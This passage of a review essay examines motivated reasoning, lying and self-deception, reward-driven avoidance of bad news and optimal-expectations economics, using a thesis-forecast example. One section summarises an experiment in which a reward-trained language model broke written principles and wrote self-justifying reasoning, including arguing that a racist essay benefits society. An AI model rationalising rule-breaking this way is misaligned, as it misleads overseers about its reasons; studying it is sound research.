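# Honest reports under reward: motivated reasoning, commitment and the Litany of Tarski

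## Belief, report and reward

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion the reasoner would like to reach. Francis Bacon described the habit in 1620. Psychologists have since studied how wishes influence reasoning, while philosophers have asked what self-deception is and economists have asked what people will say for money. Honesty is a related problem, because someone who gains comfort, money or approval from one answer may come to believe it or may say it without believing it. A listener hears the same words in both cases, but the remedies differ, since a promise to say what one believes does little to correct a belief that is already wrong.

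Suppose a supervisor asks a doctoral student how likely she is to finish her thesis by June. Given the chapters she has written and the time each one took, the evidence supports a probability of 0.40. Call this the warranted probability, p. She herself believes the chance is 0.50; this is her belief, b. What she tells her supervisor is 0.80, and this is her report, r. The report overshoots the evidence by 0.40, and the overshoot splits into two parts:

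r − p = (b − p) + (r − b)

0.40 = 0.10 + 0.30

The split is worth making because the two parts have different causes, even though the algebra is trivial, since b cancels. Something in her reasoning had already raised her belief 0.10 above what the evidence supported before she spoke, and she added the other 0.30 when she spoke.

The warranted probability depends on the evidence the student had in the meeting, not on what happens in June. If she does finish on time, her 0.80 will look better than 0.40 would have, but her evidence supported only 0.40. Settling whether she exaggerated would take more than one thesis; it would take the results of, say, a hundred students in her position, about forty of whom should finish on time. Philosophers also distinguish b from p. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili separates psychological certainty, which depends only on the speaker's confidence, from epistemic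 certainty, which depends on how good the speaker's reasons are.

Different speakers can reach the same error by different routes, or reach no error at all by a crooked one:

| Speaker | p | b | r | b − p | r − b | r − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A sincere optimist | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A well-informed liar | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
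| A hedging optimist | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The optimist's report is sincere, meaning that it matches her belief, but it misleads the supervisor as much as the liar's does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives examples of a sincere statement that is false and a lie that is true. In the first, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He is wrong, but he believes it, so he has not lied. In the second, Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall*, tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is with his cousins, so he has lied, but the man happens to be in the cemetery. Similarly, the hedging optimist reports the warranted number because she states a lower number than the one she believes, which was too high.

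A supervisor can rely on the number only if the error in the student's belief and the error in her report of it are both small, or known well enough to subtract. If the supervisor knew that this student's belief is always 0.10 too high and that the student always adds another 0.30 when reporting it, she could subtract 0.40 and be as well informed as by an honest and accurate student. If she knew only about the 0.30, she would correct a report of 0.80 to 0.50 instead of 0.40. Subtraction also requires the student's habit to be steady, and it fails near the top of the scale. With 0.40 added, warranted probabilities of 0.60 and 0.75 both produce a report of 1. If a student reports 0.80 whatever the state of her chapters, her report can't be corrected because it carries no information.

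The arithmetic covers only the question she answers. She could truthfully say that four of her six chapters are with a second reader, without mentioning that the other two need data she has not collected. Philosophers call this paltering. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. For the proposition Mary states, r equals b, yet John ends up falsely believing that she has not seen Valentino.

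### How a wish gets into a belief

Most later work on the gap between b and p starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. In Kunda's account, someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it may be, and uses the beliefs and rules of inference she considers most appropriate. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses the beliefs and rules she considers most likely to produce it.

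The student, who wants a June date, might search her memory and recall the chapter she wrote in three weeks in February but not the one that took the whole autumn. She might then form a theory that she works best under a deadline, which also supports June. Kunda gives a similar example, in which people who want to expect academic success may recall more of their successes than their failures and may construct theories about why their particular personality suits them to it. The student's memories can all be accurate and still be a biased selection. She does not notice herself selecting, so she keeps an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

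On this account, people believe what they want to believe, in Kunda's words, "only to the extent that reason permits". The reasoner tries to justify the conclusion she wants well enough to persuade a dispassionate observer, and she draws it only if she can find the evidence to do so. The student can talk herself from 0.40 up to 0.50, but with two chapters unwritten she probably cannot talk herself up to 0.95. This limit does not apply to the 0.30 she added in speaking, since she can say 0.95 while believing 0.50 without an argument that convinces her. The main limits on what she says are the chance that her supervisor will not believe her and the lying cost, which is what a speaker loses in conscience or reputation by stating what he does not believe.

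It is less clear how much the wish influences reasoning. Kunda suggested that it may only determine which question people ask. People who test a hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it, even when they have no stake in it, so a student who asks herself "Will I finish by June?" looks for reasons why she will. If she had asked "Will I still be writing in September?", the same habit would have led her to think of the autumn chapter. The wish may also have a further effect, leading her to keep asking convenient questions until an answer suits her. Kunda left this open, and conceded that the evidence for a biased search through memory was mostly indirect.

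Accuracy goals don't guarantee accuracy. They help a person who has a better method available, recognises it as better and can use it when she needs it. A person who sincerely trusts a bad method will apply it with more care and may end up further off. The Litany of Tarski, a formula in which the speaker wishes for a true belief whichever way the facts fall, is in effect an attempt to summon an accuracy goal at will. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the wish to be right and the wish for a particular outcome as separate quantities, so a person can have both strongly. A student who must decide by March whether to give notice on her flat badly needs an accurate answer about June, and would still like that answer to be yes.

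### Lying, self-deception, wishful thinking and error

On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. Lying is therefore entirely a matter of r − b, and the strength of the speaker's evidence is irrelevant. Nobody can lie to herself in the strict sense, since the definition requires another person.

The definition is hard to apply to beliefs that come in degrees. Suppose the student drops the number and says, "I'll be done by June." Marsili proposes that a speaker lies if she believes her statement is more likely to be false than true. By this test, the student would have been lying if she had believed the probability was 0.40, as the evidence supports, but she is not lying because she believes it is 0.50. A shift of 0.10 that she did not notice has turned a lie into a statement made in uncertainty, which she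 would feel less guilty about. Other philosophers dispute where the boundary lies, but any boundary based on the speaker's belief will let unnoticed shifts have a similar effect.

When the speaker does state a degree of confidence, Marsili measures insincerity by the gap between that and her actual confidence. People also judge the gap by its direction. Someone who thinks a thing probable and calls it certain seems more insincere than someone who thinks it probable and says "perhaps", even if the two gaps are the same size, because people take the understatement for caution. Some speakers have no belief to compare with the report. A student who has never considered whether June is realistic, and says 0.80 because supervisors like to hear that sort of thing, is bullshitting in Harry Frankfurt's sense. She has no b, so the decomposition does not apply to her report.

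Self-deception belongs on the other side, in b − p. In the broad sense, it means believing something against one's evidence because one is motivated to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two paradoxes that arise from the older view, which modelled self-deception on deceiving someone else. The student would have to believe both that she will not finish, as deceiver, and that she will, as deceived. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself without being aware of it. Some philosophers still treat self-deception as intentional but divide the mind, or spread the process over time. For example, an official destroys the records of his wrongdoing and plants false ones, forgets over the following year that he did so, and then honestly believes the files.

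Alfred Mele drops both requirements, so a self-deceiver needs neither a plan nor a second, hidden belief. On his account, a person enters self-deception if (1) the belief she acquires is false, (2) her motivation biased how she treated the relevant data, (3) that treatment produced the belief in an ordinary way, (4) the data she has favour the opposite, (5) she is aware of a significant chance that the opposite is true, and (6) she mistakes her reasoning for properly directed critical reflection. Critics ask why, on this account, many strong desires produce no bias. Mele replies that it depends on how bad a mistake in either direction would be for the person. The student at 0.50 does not meet his conditions, since she has only drifted and has not come to believe that she will finish. The sincere optimist at 0.80 might meet them, but only if June passes without a thesis, so whether she is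 self-deceived depends partly on how things turn out. Comparing b with p avoids this oddity.

Wishful thinking is harder to distinguish from self-deception, and philosophers disagree about how to do it. Those who think self-deception is intentional say that the wishful thinker lacks the intention. Others say that the self-deceiver recognises the evidence against her belief, or at least has more of it than the wishful thinker does. On that view, a student who never looked up how long her chapters took is a wishful thinker, while one who has the dates in front of her and explains each one away is deceiving herself. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who is at some level aware of the signs that her business will fail, but maintains that things are picking up and takes out a loan.

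A plain error can produce the same number. The student may have misread her log and counted a draft chapter as finished, which would make her belief 0.10 too high without any wish being involved. Nobody can distinguish this from motivated reasoning by looking at the belief alone. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss the broader problem of observational equivalence, in which a biased judgment might come from a desire or from a prior belief, and the two are hard to separate because people very often want to be true what they already had reason to believe. Changing the wish while holding the evidence fixed would help to separate them. If the student's funding were extended until December and she now had reasons to prefer a slower finish, an estimate of 0.50 that came from her wish should fall, while one that came from a misread log would not change.

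### What the reward is for

The supervisor wants a plain yes or no, and she offers £50. She might pay it if the student says yes, or she might pay it in July if the student's answer turns out to have been right. Under the first offer, "yes" earns £50 whatever the student believes. Under the second, the evidence makes "no" worth £30 on average and "yes" worth £20, so a student who believed what the evidence supports would say no.

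The actual student believes 0.50, so she expects £25 from either answer and has no financial reason to prefer one. Paying her for a correct answer removes her reason to misstate her belief. It does not by itself correct the belief, although the prospect of losing the money may lead her to check her log again. Psychologists create an accuracy goal in a similar way. As Kunda describes it, they raise the stakes of a wrong judgment without making any particular conclusion more attractive.

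In ordinary life, most offers are of the first kind and involve no money. The supervisor's smile when she hears "June" is a short-term reward for the report, meaning one that comes before the consequences of being wrong. Relief at being on schedule rewards the belief, and the student can feel it without telling anyone her answer. It is an open question whether a reward for the report also changes the belief. Kunda's definition of motivation includes any preference about the outcome, and a cash payment could create one. Hutmacher and colleagues also discuss a narrower view, on which such specific goals bias reasoning only to the extent that they affect the person's idea of who she is. If that is right, £50 for a "yes" should mostly increase r − b, and would increase b − p mainly in a student who prides herself on finishing things on time.

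### Questions with one witness

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can check the student's forecast in June. But many of the questions a supervisor might ask are about her feelings, motives and beliefs, such as whether she is happy with the project, why she chose this topic, and whether she really believes her own forecast. Often she is the only person who can observe these.

The student can be unreliable about her own mind even though she is the only witness to it. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people have limited direct access to their own attitudes and infer them from their behavior, roughly as an onlooker would. Kunda did not think this could explain away the effects of motivation, but if it is even partly true, b can differ from p when the question is about the speaker herself. The student may infer that she loves the project from the fact that she has spent four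 years on it. The question about her forecast asks for her belief about a belief, and she can be wrong about that too.

An outsider also has more trouble telling the two parts of the error apart. Kunda notes that if a person who would like to be outgoing reports mostly outgoing memories, the wish may have shaped what she remembered, or she may simply have wanted to present herself that way. With the thesis, an outsider would at least know by July whether the student had finished, and could learn from a series of such forecasts how far her reports exceed the facts. No later event settles whether she is happy. The supervisor therefore has no obvious way to reward a correct answer to that question, and any reward, even just the supervisor's visible relief at hearing "yes, very", depends on which answer the student gives, whether or not it is true.

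## How short-term reward steers attention and reasoning

A supervisor's smile comes after the student has answered, but other rewards come while she is still deciding what to look up and how long to think about it. Suppose she suspects that she has overspent her grant. She could find out by opening her budget file, but that would make her feel sick within seconds. The benefit of knowing, perhaps avoiding a late fee, would come weeks later, and she might not notice it.

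The simplest theory of what happens next is reinforcement learning: an act that brings a bad feeling becomes less likely, and one that brings a good feeling becomes more likely. A common version gives each act a value, V, and corrects it after every trial:

V ← V + a(R − V)

R is how good or bad the outcome felt, and a is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome that a single trial closes. In this example, the act is "open the budget file", V starts at 0, a = 0.5, and R = −1 each time she opens it. The last column assumes that each opening also saves her a late fee worth 3 on the same scale, and that the rule includes this saving in R, so R = 2.

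| Opening | V before | R − V | V after | V after, if the later saving counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.875 | 1.75 |

After three openings, she has learned to avoid the act, even though it was worth doing each time. This simple rule credits the act only with the feeling that immediately follows. By the time the fee would have been due, she has done many other things, and she doesn't feel the absence of a fee. More complex learning rules credit early acts for later outcomes, and a person can also work out the connection by thinking. But to do that she has to think about her budget, which also feels bad.

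V then gets stuck, because it changes only when she opens the file. Suppose a new instalment of the grant arrives, so that opening the file would now feel mildly good (R = 0.5). A single look would raise V from −0.875 to about −0.19, and further looks would make it positive, but she doesn't open the file.

Her belief that "it is probably fine" survives in the same way. She has stopped doing the one thing that could contradict it, though nothing in the rule makes the belief stronger. The belief becomes distorted when she forgets why she has seen so little bad news. Until then she is only ignorant, because what is in the file is not part of her evidence. Suppose she opened the file in six of the last ten months, when she expected to be within budget, and she was within budget in five of them. She concludes that she is within budget about 83% of the time. But she skipped the other four months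 because she had been spending heavily. If a fair estimate of her chance of being within budget in each of those months is 25%, the figure for all ten is 60%. Her estimate is about 23 percentage points too high, even though she read every number correctly.

### What reward can train and what it would ruin

Reward can't train the whole mind in this way, as Scott Alexander explains in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who is mauled by a lion on a trip to Lion Country should become less inclined to plan such trips, and reinforcement teaches this well. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If that bad feeling trained her visual cortex, she would learn not to recognise lions, which would get her eaten. Alexander infers that there are two types of brain region, "basically behavioral" ones, which reward and punishment improve, and "basically epistemic" ones, which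 they would make worse.

Some acts fall between moving and perceiving. A person who glimpses a big yellowish blob has to turn her head to find out whether it is a lion, and there is a fair chance she will learn something bad. Alexander thinks most people would turn. Yet people who are fairly sure they are behind on their taxes dread opening the program that would tell them, and their finances get worse. He suggests that a task as new as doing taxes may be handled partly by brain regions that reward can train and partly by regions it can't. The trainable regions can't handle all of it, or people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. But if those regions handled 5% of it, that could be enough to teach people not to check.

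Alexander labels this as speculation and ends by asking readers for research on which parts of the brain reward can train. The 5% is an illustration, and he measured nothing. He leaves open whether the mixture is an accident or whether evolution put some political thinking on trainable circuits to keep people happy and conformist. In his proposal, reward can affect both whether a person looks for a contrary fact and how far she changes her mind once she has seen it, which is a stronger claim than saying it affects only whether she looks.

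Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, explains much the same behaviour with a weaker assumption. In his account, prediction errors train beliefs. The brain predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, so nobody spends the day opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full of cash. But reward trains decisions, including decisions about where to look, what to read and what to keep thinking about, and Byrnes calls this a loophole. A person who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent can't simply decide to believe it, but she can search for news about violent socialists, read the top fifty stories, and avoid thinking about how she chose them. She then comes to believe it sincerely, through ordinary learning from those stories.

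The loophole also affects when people stop thinking. To look for ways her new widget might fail, a designer has to keep the unpleasant thought "and then the widget will fail" in mind. She may never begin the search, and if she does, Byrnes expects her to "quit at the slightest excuse". Working out how to open a coconut feels easier because the imagined result is welcome. Companies sometimes give the search for flaws to a red team, a separate group whose role is to want the plan to fail.

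Motivated stopping means ending an inquiry because the latest answer is welcome, and motivated continuation means carrying on because the answer so far is unwelcome. Together they suggest how people might keep asking questions until an answer suits them, a possibility Kunda left open. Suppose the student asks her colleagues one at a time whether June is realistic, and stops at the first yes. If each colleague independently has a 40% chance of saying yes, the chance that she gets one within five conversations is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, even though every colleague answers honestly. Four noes and a yes are poor support for June, so she would be misled only if she let the yes settle the question and disregarded the noes before it.

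### Where excuses come from

People produce reasons, often quite good ones, for doing what they already want to do. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, John Wentworth gives the example of playing Civ, a computer game, at ten in the evening. He knows he should get ready for bed, but it occurs to him that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad. Nobody else is in the room to persuade, which is one of his reasons for doubting the theory that motivated reasoning evolved for dealing with other people. Another is that people defend themselves even when an apology would plainly serve them better.

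Wentworth proposes instead that the brain has two ways of evaluating plans. The older one is emotional and short-sighted, and searches for outputs to the rest of the brain that will soon lead to something pleasant. The newer one considers the longer term, including tomorrow's tiredness and other people's opinions. In an animal without the newer planner, a successful output might just be a movement towards food. In a person, the newer planner can veto the game, so the outputs that succeed are excuses that satisfy it. On this model, the older search process produces these excuses by working as it always did.

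He thinks motivated reasoning reduced fitness even in the ancestral environment. In his view, it survives because general long-range planning evolved recently and was so useful that it spread despite this side effect, which evolution has not had time to remove. Evidence that many other mammals reason in a similarly motivated way would count against this explanation, since it would suggest that the trait is older and that evolution had plenty of time to remove it.

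In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Byrnes argued that motivated reasoning is the default for any brain that selects thoughts by how good they seem. He thought it needed no special evolutionary explanation, just as nobody asks why humans never evolved to fly. If a possibility is unpleasant, such a brain will learn not to think about it. He doubted that there is an elegant way to prevent this without a different planning algorithm, if one exists. He also asked how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse engages in motivated reasoning, and saw no evidence either way.

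A third commenter pointed out that the two views are mostly compatible. A short-range process could be putting pressure on a long-range one, as Wentworth says, and removing the arrangement could also do more harm than good, as Byrnes says. Wentworth and Byrnes disagree about how old the fault is and whether evolution would eventually fix it.

Gamblers pose a problem for the two-planner model. Another commenter observed that people overrate their next lottery ticket, and competitors overrate their chances of winning, when the mistake seems to bring no short-term benefit. An excuse for playing Civ gets the player another half hour of Civ, but a gambler who overrates a ticket he has already bought gets nothing more for it, unless the belief is itself a benefit. It may well be, if hope is pleasant. Economists call such pleasure anticipatory utility. But this reply makes the theory harder to test,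 because if any belief can count as pleasant just because a person holds it, no belief could be evidence against the theory. A test would need a separate measure of how pleasant the belief is, for example by asking gamblers how they feel when they think about the draw, and would then check whether those who enjoy it most also overrate their tickets most.

Byrnes gives a counterexample to his own rule that the prospect of a welcome conclusion motivates a search. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, without wanting any of them to be true. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. Anxiety, like an itch, restricts what a person can think about, whether or not the thoughts feel good. This is plausible, but he now has one mechanism for avoiding unpleasant thoughts and another for dwelling on them. The account predicts little about any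 particular worry until he can say in advance which mechanism will operate.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these accounts:

- **Other animals.** A mouse that avoided a signal because it often announced bad news, even though seeing the signal cost nothing and helped it to prepare, would support the simple learning account. It would not refute Wentworth, whose model is about excuses that overcome a long-range planner. For that, an experimenter would need an animal to behave as if it had found a reason, and nobody in the exchange proposed a way to recognise this.
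- **Speed of feedback.** Byrnes notes that most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because a wrong belief soon gets them wet, while wrong beliefs about politics rarely cost the believer anything directly. If fast, personal feedback generally removes the bias, that favours learning. The Civ player is a difficulty here, since he pays for his excuses every morning and makes them again at night. Perhaps eight hours is already too long a delay.
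- **Belief change with attention held equal.** If reward works only through the loophole, two people who attend equally to the same facts should learn equally from them, whether the news is good or bad. If Alexander is right that reward can reach the updating itself, they should not.

*Forming beliefs*, a review article, offers some evidence on the last of these. It argues that people learn from desirable and undesirable information by different rules, and that this difference positively biases their beliefs about themselves. This seems to support Alexander, but two people shown the same number don't necessarily give it equal attention. If one dwells on it while the other moves on, the loophole could still explain the difference.

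### Investors who don't look

Outside the laboratory, people's avoidance of bad news is best measured in online investment accounts, because the companies that run them record every login. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, tested whether investors look at their portfolios less when they have reason to expect losses. Investors hear news about the whole market without effort, but they have to log in to learn how their own holdings have done.

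The Swedish data cover a public pension scheme from January 2002 to October 2004, with about 10,900 logins a day. After subtracting the visits in which people changed their investments, the researchers found that a market return one percentage point higher went with 120 to 140 more look-ups a day, or just over 1%. At Vanguard, an American investment company with about 417,000 logins a day between January 2006 and June 2008, the same difference went with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, or roughly 4–6%. The Swedish result was statistically weaker in one of its two versions. People might look more often when prices rise because newspapers then write more about shares. Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that newspapers do this, and added that if they do, the reason would still need explaining. One possible reason, they suggested, is that readers want more market news in good times, as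 the ostrich effect would predict.

In their own explanation, the investor decides whether to look by thinking ahead, rather than from a habit trained by the update rule. They assume that news affects her more when she looks at it directly, by an extra fraction α, and that if she doesn't look, her sense of what she normally owns adjusts more slowly, by a fraction θ, so that she feels part of the news later. For an investor who is indifferent to risk, the advantage of looking now is (α − θ)m, where m is how good or bad the market news was. With α = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, market news of +10 makes looking worth +3, and news of −10 makes it worth −3. She could therefore avoid logging in after bad news even if she had never had a bad experience with the login page. Both theories predict fewer logins after the market falls, so these data can't be used to distinguish a trained habit from a choice made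 with foresight.

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) followed 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. The researchers chose people who received no paper statements, so that logins would capture most of the attention they paid to their accounts. Logins were 9.5% lower on days after the market fell. Trading can't explain many of the logins, since the median investor logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one. People who held only bonds logged in more when the stock market was down than when it was up, which fits the idea that they were looking for good news, or at least had no bad news to fear. Investors who logged in less after market falls in 2007 also tended to do so in 2008.

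The pattern broke down when the news was very bad. After one-day falls larger than about 3%, investors' desire for information outweighed their reluctance to look, and in late 2008 many people checked their accounts when they must have expected to see losses. The update rule alone predicts that people would look less after larger losses, since a larger loss means a lower R. Anxiety of the kind Byrnes describes might explain why they looked, and so might a sensible judgment that the decision had become too important to ignore. Sicherman and colleagues also point out that avoidance may have saved some of the ostriches from selling in a panic, since they traded less in falling markets.

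Not all replications have been clear. *The meerkat effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014) studied how personality and market returns affect portfolio monitoring in a small sample of survey respondents, and Sicherman and colleagues describe its results as mixed. Bank accounts show a pattern closer to the student's budget file. *The Ostrich in Us* (Olafsson and Pagel, 2017) found that people log in when income arrives, and look more when they have more cash, less consumer debt, or a balance that has just turned from negative to positive. Some of this could be practical, since someone who has just been paid has bills to settle. But people could avoid substantial penalty payments by checking more often.

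Investors who know only how the market index moved can avoid learning how their own shares did by not logging in. The newest test of the ostrich effect suggests that they also avoid looking at losses they already know about. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) used investors' login records and individual shareholdings from Barclays Stockbroking, a British trading platform. People logged in more after a newly bought share had gained than after it had lost, even though they apparently knew the result already. This was true even when the market was closed. Among investors who logged in on a Saturday, those whose new share had risen on Friday were more likely to log in again on Sunday, when there was nothing new to see.

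In the first of three follow-up experiments, the researchers emailed investors the recent performance of a share they owned and offered to pay them to answer a further survey about it. Those whose share had gained were 20.8% more likely to take part than those whose share had lost. In the second, doubling the payment had less effect on participation than whether the share had gained or lost. In the third, promising new information about the share made little difference. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues conclude that people were mainly avoiding attention to bad news, whether or not they already knew it.

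This fits Byrnes's claim that reward acts on attention, and the first half of the budget story, in which people look less because looking feels bad. It does not confirm the second half, in which an untested belief drifts away from the evidence. An investor who avoids thinking about her losses may still know exactly how much she has lost. Logins only record where people look, so testing whether ostriches also overestimate their wealth would require asking them for a figure and comparing it with the account.

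### Rewarding a language model for its answers

An experimenter can set a language model's reward herself, whereas she can rarely say exactly what a person's reward was. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model to favour one kind of answer, gave it written principles that demanded the opposite, and examined the reasoning it wrote before answering. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and three sets of questions: 300 requests for harmful help, 288 choices between a safe option and a gamble, and 299 choices between a reward now and a larger one later. For each of the two sets of choices, they trained the model separately towards each option, which made five settings.

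In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, each with its reasoning followed by an answer. For the harmful requests, a second copy of Llama scored each response from 1 to 10 for how fully it complied. For the choices, a response scored 1 if it recommended the option the researchers wanted and 0 otherwise. Responses in the wrong format lost points. Training then shifted the model toward responses like the highest-scoring one and away from those like the lowest-scoring one. After ten rounds, the model usually earned the maximum reward.

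The test used about 60 new questions per setting, and this time the prompt included the principles, which the researchers call a constitution. Under these principles, a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests had to consider the user's intent and the potential risks, and one that had learned to prefer the immediate reward had to favour the later one. In all five settings, the more training the model had received, the less it obeyed the principles. It usually argued that they permitted the answer it had learned to give, and seldom just ignored them. In one case it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

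To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rating rose steadily over the ten rounds, though they plot the rise without reporting a single number for it. The share of fully genuine reasoning fell about as fast as obedience did. As a check, one of them rated 50 examples from the eighth round of one setting by hand. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, and in one case they were 1 and 5. Each experiment ran only once, so nobody knows how much the curves would vary between runs.

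Part of the effect may come from the wording of the test. In the four choice settings, the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which invites a justification after the fact. When the researchers told the model just to follow the principles, it did so more often on average. But in most settings obedience still fell with training, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly.

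The experiment shows that rewarding answers can be enough to produce self-justifying reasoning. The researchers could not have rewarded excuses for breaking the principles, because the principles were absent during training. But they did reinforce whatever reasoning had led to a high-scoring answer, since it was part of the same response. The model had no partner to placate and no reputation to protect, yet it still made excuses, as Wentworth's player does when he is alone. It made them for cautious answers as readily as for risky ones, depending on which had earned the reward.

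This doesn't show that human brains work the same way. Before this training began, Llama had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of excuses, so it may have been reproducing a human habit rather than arriving at it independently. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish distorted reasoning from reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model chose, and allow that a model could believe its own distorted reasoning or write careful reasoning that had little to do with its choice. In the terms used for the student, they measured the report and the argument for it, but not a belief.

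The training also had no equivalent of the delay that makes the budget file hard to open, because an answer's only consequence was its score. Byrnes thinks the brain separates what prediction trains from what reward trains, but this procedure adjusted the same network for both the reasoning and the answer. Alexander and Byrnes disagree about whether reward can affect how a brain that also learns by prediction updates its beliefs, and an experiment on a network without that separation can't settle the question.

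## When a comforting belief outweighs its cost

In the model in *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2004), a person's happiness at any moment includes anticipatory utility, which is the pleasure or distress she feels now about what she expects to happen later. A student who expects to finish in June already feels some pleasure about it in March, and she feels more if she overestimates her chance of finishing by then.

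The student's optimism has a limit because she also acts on what she believes. Nobody can enjoy believing she will be rich tomorrow while saving as if she will be poor. If the student is convinced she will finish her thesis in June, she gives notice on her flat, and she may have nowhere to live in July with the thesis still unfinished. Brunnermeier and Parker define optimal beliefs as those that give a person the highest average happiness over her life, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and the results of her decisions. They calculate those results with the true probabilities. They also rule out belief in the impossible, so a person can overestimate the chance that her lottery ticket will win but can't expect to win a lottery she never entered.

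Economists usually defend accurate beliefs by arguing that they lead to the best decisions and therefore to the best life. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that this follows only if expecting a good or bad future doesn't affect how a person feels today. They find it inconsistent to suppose that people care enough about the future to plan for it but feel nothing when they think about it.

### Why a little optimism is cheap

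Suppose the student is deciding how much of her savings to spend before June. Some amount is best given a 0.40 chance of finishing, and small departures from it hardly matter. Spending £200 too much does roughly a hundred times as much harm as spending £20 too much, because each extra pound comes out of something she needs more. But each extra point of belief adds about as much pleasure as the one before. A bias one tenth the size therefore gives one tenth of the pleasure but does only one hundredth of the harm. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. For someone who starts with accurate beliefs, a small enough amount of optimism usually brings more pleasure than harm.

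A simplified version, much cruder than Brunnermeier and Parker's own model, has the same logic. Let g be the pleasure of each unit of belief and c the cost of acting on a wrong one. The belief b that leaves the student happiest overall maximises

g·b − c(b − p)²

The slope of this expression is g − 2c(b − p), which is zero at the maximum, so

b = p + g/(2c)

With p = 0.40, g = 0.2 and c = 1, her belief settles at 0.50, the same as in her supervisor's office. The bias of 0.10 gives her 0.02 of pleasure and a penalty of 0.01.

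| Bias (b − p) | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.0900 | −0.0300 |

Doubling the pleasure doubles the bias, and doubling the harm from mistakes halves it. The bias doesn't depend on the warranted probability in this version, so she would add the same 0.10 to her probability for a hopeless thesis as for a promising one.

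The squared loss suits decisions that she can adjust by degrees, like spending, but giving notice on a flat is all or nothing. If she should give notice only when the probability of June is at least 0.45, her belief can drift from 0.40 to 0.44 without changing her decision. At 0.50, she gives notice when she shouldn't and bears the full loss from that mistake.

In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's cases, an optimistic investor either puts more into a risky share than an investor with accurate beliefs would, or bets in the opposite direction. She will also buy an asset with a small chance of a huge payout, even if it loses money on average. In another case, a worker with an uncertain income expects to earn more than she will and overspends when young. Each year she lowers her expectations, on average, and concludes that she has been unlucky.

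They then offer this worker a contract that replaces her uncertain income with its average value. If the risk is small, she may refuse it, because she expects to earn more than the average. If the risk is large, refusing would do her so much harm that her optimal belief is realistic, and she accepts. On this theory, people should be more accurate when they have more to lose. If that is right, anyone who wants an accurate forecast from the student can get one by giving her more to lose from a mistake.

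### Nobody chooses a belief

The obvious objection is that people can't choose their beliefs. If the student knew she had added 0.10 for comfort, she would presumably subtract it. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that the process is "hard-wired and subconscious", and that the person doesn't know her beliefs may be biased. They imagine an author who first thinks his paper "will be easy to write" and examines that belief more carefully only when something depends on it, such as when he is invited to present the results next week.

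So the model describes where beliefs end up without implying that anyone aimed for them. The student could arrive at 0.50 by avoiding her records, like the investors who don't log in. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to support, because plenty of theories predict that people will be optimistic. On Kunda's account, for instance, the student's evidence limits her optimism, whereas in Brunnermeier and Parker's model the limit is the cost of that optimism to her. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the pleasure, the cost and the evidence separately.

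### Electric shocks and blurred patterns

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, held in an Amsterdam laboratory, participants wore an electrode on the wrist and judged whether a striped patch, shown on a screen for 150 milliseconds, tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the patch had that tilt, they had a one in three chance of a painful shock within the next eight seconds; otherwise they were safe.

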